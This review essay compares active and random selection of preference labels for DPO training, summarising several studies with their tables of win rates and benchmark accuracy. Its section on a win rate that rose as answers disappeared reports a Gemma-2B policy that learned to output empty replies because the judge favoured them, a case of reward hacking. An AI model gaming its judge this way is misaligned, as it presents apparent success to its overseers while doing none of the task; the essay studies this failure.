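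The experiments used policies with between 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters and three seeds per setting. The judges included DeBERTa (a small and relatively weak reward model), Skywork (a stronger one), Beaver (a reward model intended for safety) and OpenAI's GPT-5 family. Win rates are measured against the starting model. One passage of the paper describes a separate judge for evaluation, but in the experimental set-up the judge that supplied the training labels also does the evaluation.

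The second measure is the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, mostly of reading and common sense. Training a model to be harmless isn't meant to raise these scores, so a small increase matters little. A large fall means that training has damaged the model.

The results for Qwen3-1.7B, trained to be harmless, depend heavily on the judge:

| Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
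|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 0.602 | 0.605 | +0.02 | −0.58 |
| DeBERTa | 0.979 | 0.967 | −5.33 | −2.07 |
| Skywork | 0.609 | 0.615 | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.851 | 0.664 | +0.48 | +0.71 |

In every row, one selection method has the higher win rate and the other has the better accuracy change. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The 0.187 difference in win rate with GPT-5-mini is too large for that, but the corresponding difference in accuracy, 0.23 points, is only about as large as its standard error.

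With the same judge, win rate and benchmark accuracy conflict more clearly for Llama-3.2-3B. Random sampling has the higher win rate, 0.855 to 0.785, but active selection raises benchmark accuracy by 1.18 points, compared with only 0.06 for random sampling. The accuracy difference is about seven times its standard error.

Across all 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, random sampling had the higher win rate in 17, and active selection had the better accuracy change in 16. The better method differed between the two measures in 14 of the 27, about as often as expected by chance. On general instructions with Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, random sampling had the higher win rate with all three GPT-5 judges. With two of those judges, the active method's win rate was slightly below 0.5, so the policy did no better than before training.

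Each round of labelling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random sampling, which makes active selection 20.2 times as slow. Oh and colleagues conclude that the small benefits don't justify the extra time. That conclusion is reasonable when a model provides the labels in moments. If doctors had to make the comparisons, three extra minutes of computing per round would hardly matter, and the choice of method would depend mainly on whether active selection saved any labels.

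*Random Is Hard to Beat* acknowledges that its title is too broad for a study of one selection rule, and that policies above 7 billion parameters may behave differently. A rule such as DRTS might do better, but it needs some bad answers in the pool, and a single well-trained policy may not generate many.

### A win rate that rose as the answers disappeared

The most striking result from Oh and colleagues is a Gemma-2B policy that learned to write nothing at all. They trained it with Beaver as the judge and checked 16 responses at intervals:

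| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 205.8 | 0 of 16 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 1 of 16 |
| 200 | 58.6 | 10 of 16 |
| 300 | 4.0 | 15 of 16 |
| 500 and later | 0.0 | 16 of 16 |

Its win rate rose from 0.50 to more than 0.70. The paper doesn't state which selection method this run used. It attributes the collapse to over-optimising the proxy judge, the same process by which a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes.

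A modest bias in the judge is enough to cause this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge prefers an empty reply to the starting model's reply 70% of the time, perhaps because an empty reply contains nothing harmful. At first only one reply in 20 is empty, so about one pair in ten contains exactly one empty reply. The labels in those pairs usually favour the empty reply, so DPO makes empty replies more likely. The next round then contains more of these mixed pairs, which speeds up the process. A policy that writes nothing would end with a win rate of 0.70, which would look like a success if the judge's scores were the only measure.

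A selection rule can avoid pairs like these, but it can't correct their labels, because those come from the biased judge. Labels from people would probably stop the process early on. Using the same judge for labelling and evaluation is risky even if both selection methods are evaluated by the same judge, because the method that teaches the judge's preferences faster will also teach its mistakes faster.

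Some collapsed policies still produce text. For example, a Llama policy trained on DeBERTa's labels answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about a rigged election. The Qwen3-1.7B policy trained with random sampling and DeBERTa had the highest win rate of any setting, 0.979, but lost 5.33 points of benchmark accuracy. The standard deviation across the three seeds was only 1.50, so all three must have lost accuracy.

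Other averages may reflect a single failed run. With the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points with random sampling and +0.06 ± 0.36 with active selection. The random-sampling figures would result if one run lost about 28 points and two lost less than half a point each, so the typical run with random sampling may have lost almost no accuracy.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may prevent collapses in fragile models. In six of the 27 settings, random sampling loses more than 9 points on average, with a standard deviation larger than the loss. Active selection does so in three. This favors active selection, but if each case comes from one failed run out of three, random sampling failed in six of 81 runs and active selection in three of 81, a difference that could easily be chance.

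The effect could be real. The active rule measures unpredictability by summing the surprise of every word in a response, so short responses usually score low and an empty one scores close to zero. As the policy starts to give empty replies to some prompts, the rule would tend to stop selecting them. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Looking at a few responses during training would be an easier safeguard, and would have revealed the problem in the Gemma run by step 200.

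A judge that does well on benchmarks can still be a poor labeller. The Skywork reward model that Melikidze and colleagues considered as an alternative judge scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the language model they chose, but in early experiments the policies trained on its labels were significantly worse. Most of their policy benchmarks don't depend on the judge that labelled the data, so that judge's errors are less likely to distort their results than a win rate it scored itself.

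### Why the same rule had worked before

Muldrew and colleagues had found a clear benefit from the rule that failed to beat random sampling in 2026. They trained two policies of about 800 million parameters, one to write positive film reviews and one to summarise Reddit posts, and repeated each experiment with nine seeds. The win rates were:

| Task | Labels | Random | Wide gap only | Unpredictable prompts, then wide gap |
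|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Film reviews | 512 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Film reviews | 768 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Summaries | 256 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Summaries | 384 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Summaries | 512 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The 0.06 lead on film reviews at 256 labels is more than six times its standard error, and the 0.04 lead on summaries at 512 labels is a little under three times. Choosing unpredictable prompts without looking at the gap gave no consistent improvement.

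Random sampling needed 768 film-review labels to reach a win rate of 0.88. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives about 480 labels for the combined rule, nearly 40% fewer. On summaries, the wide-gap rule reached 0.56 with 256 labels, while random sampling reached 0.55 with 256 and 0.56 with 512. The 50% reduction in labels therefore depends on a difference of 0.01 in win rate.

Muldrew and colleagues chose GPT-4 to label the pairs and score the policies after asking two models to judge the same 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 repeated its answer more than 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only about 60%, little better than guessing. But a consistent judge can still be biased, and they didn't test separately for damage to the policy, though using few labels and restarting training after each batch limited how far the policy could drift.

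Several differences between the two studies could explain their different results. Muldrew and colleagues used older, weaker models and a few hundred labels. They also retrained the policy from its starting weights each time, while Oh and colleagues updated theirs continuously over 625 training steps. Oh and colleagues favour the explanation that modern models have already learned most of what they need, so any reasonable sample of their responses is enough to steer them.

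The original argument for the rule, that wide gaps expose confident mistakes whose correction changes the policy a lot, also has a weakness. The DPO update for a pair carries a weight of

weight = σ(r(l) − r(w))

where r is the implied reward, w the preferred response and l the rejected one. If the gap is 3 and the prediction is wrong, the weight is 0.95. If the prediction is right, it is 0.05. A pair with no gap has a weight of 0.5 whichever response wins. With confident predictions that are right 70% of the time (an invented figure), a wide-gap pair has an average weight of 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32, less than a tie. By this measure, wide gaps are better than ties only if the confident predictions are wrong more than half the time.

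Retraining weakens the argument further. The implied reward of every response is zero at the starting parameters, so each time training restarts, all the pairs begin with a weight of 0.5, including the ones that exposed confident mistakes. The selected pairs did contain many such mistakes, but the benefit may have come from something else, such as the contrast in quality that also helped DRTS and DeltaUCB. If that contrast was the cause, the rule should work best where the policy writes both good and bad answers, as a small, lightly trained model does.

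### Choosing labels for the policy itself

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, found that the wide-gap rule was also unreliable on other models. It did well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random sampling on Llama-2-7B. They suggest that the rule helps early in training, when many confident predictions are wrong, and stops helping once most are right.

Their own rule looks at how each comparison would change the policy. For each response, they calculate the gradient of its implied reward, a list of numbers that describes how the reward would respond to a small change in each of the model's parameters. If g is the difference between the gradients of the two responses, the score is

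score = √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

The matrix V records the gradient differences of the pairs chosen so far, so the score is low for a pair that resembles them. If a model has two parameters and V starts as the identity matrix, every pair with a g of length 1 starts with a score of 1. After the rule picks one pair with g = (1, 0), another pair with the same g has a score of 0.71, and after ten such picks the score is 0.30. A pair with g = (0, 1) still has a score of 1.

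A language model has billions of parameters, so Lin and colleagues calculate gradients for a small set of added parameters and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude, because otherwise response length would influence which pairs the rule selects.

They object to choosing labels for a separate reward model for two reasons. First, different policies need different data, and a rule that ignores the policy can't account for this. Second, a better reward model may not lead to a better policy, because the reinforcement learning that follows may not make use of the improvement.

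To test the first point, they trained Gemma-2B on two different sets of example answers and then trained each version on three sets of preference data. One preference set gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. This result is a good reason to doubt that any fixed set of comparisons is best for every policy, although it comes from only six trained models.

The second point is plausible, and it agrees with the weak correlations that others have found under PPO. But Lin and colleagues don't test it, since they trained all their policies with DPO. The theorem behind their rule limits the error in the estimated reward difference between two responses, so it guarantees something about how well the policy's implied reward predicts preferences, but not about how good its responses will be. The proof also applies only to a simple type of neural network that is much wider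 than it needs to be in practice. They argue that the result extends to language models but don't prove it.

In the main experiments, the rule chose 50 of 3,000 pairs in each round. The pairs came from Reddit summaries and long answers to questions, and the policies were Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B. Lin and colleagues report a higher average reward than random sampling and two earlier rules in every combination they tested, although in one the methods had nearly converged by the last round. The reward model that supplied the labels also scored the policies, using only 100 prompts per task. It is a reasonable judge because it was trained on human preferences, but a policy that had learned its mistakes would also score well. Scoring the policies with a second judge as well would make the result much more convincing.

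Best-of-N avoids the reinforcement learning step that Lin and colleagues distrust. Zhao and Jun report that their rules improved on earlier methods in both reward-model accuracy and best-of-N selection. Active selection for a separate reward model is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who plans to use its scores only to filter responses.
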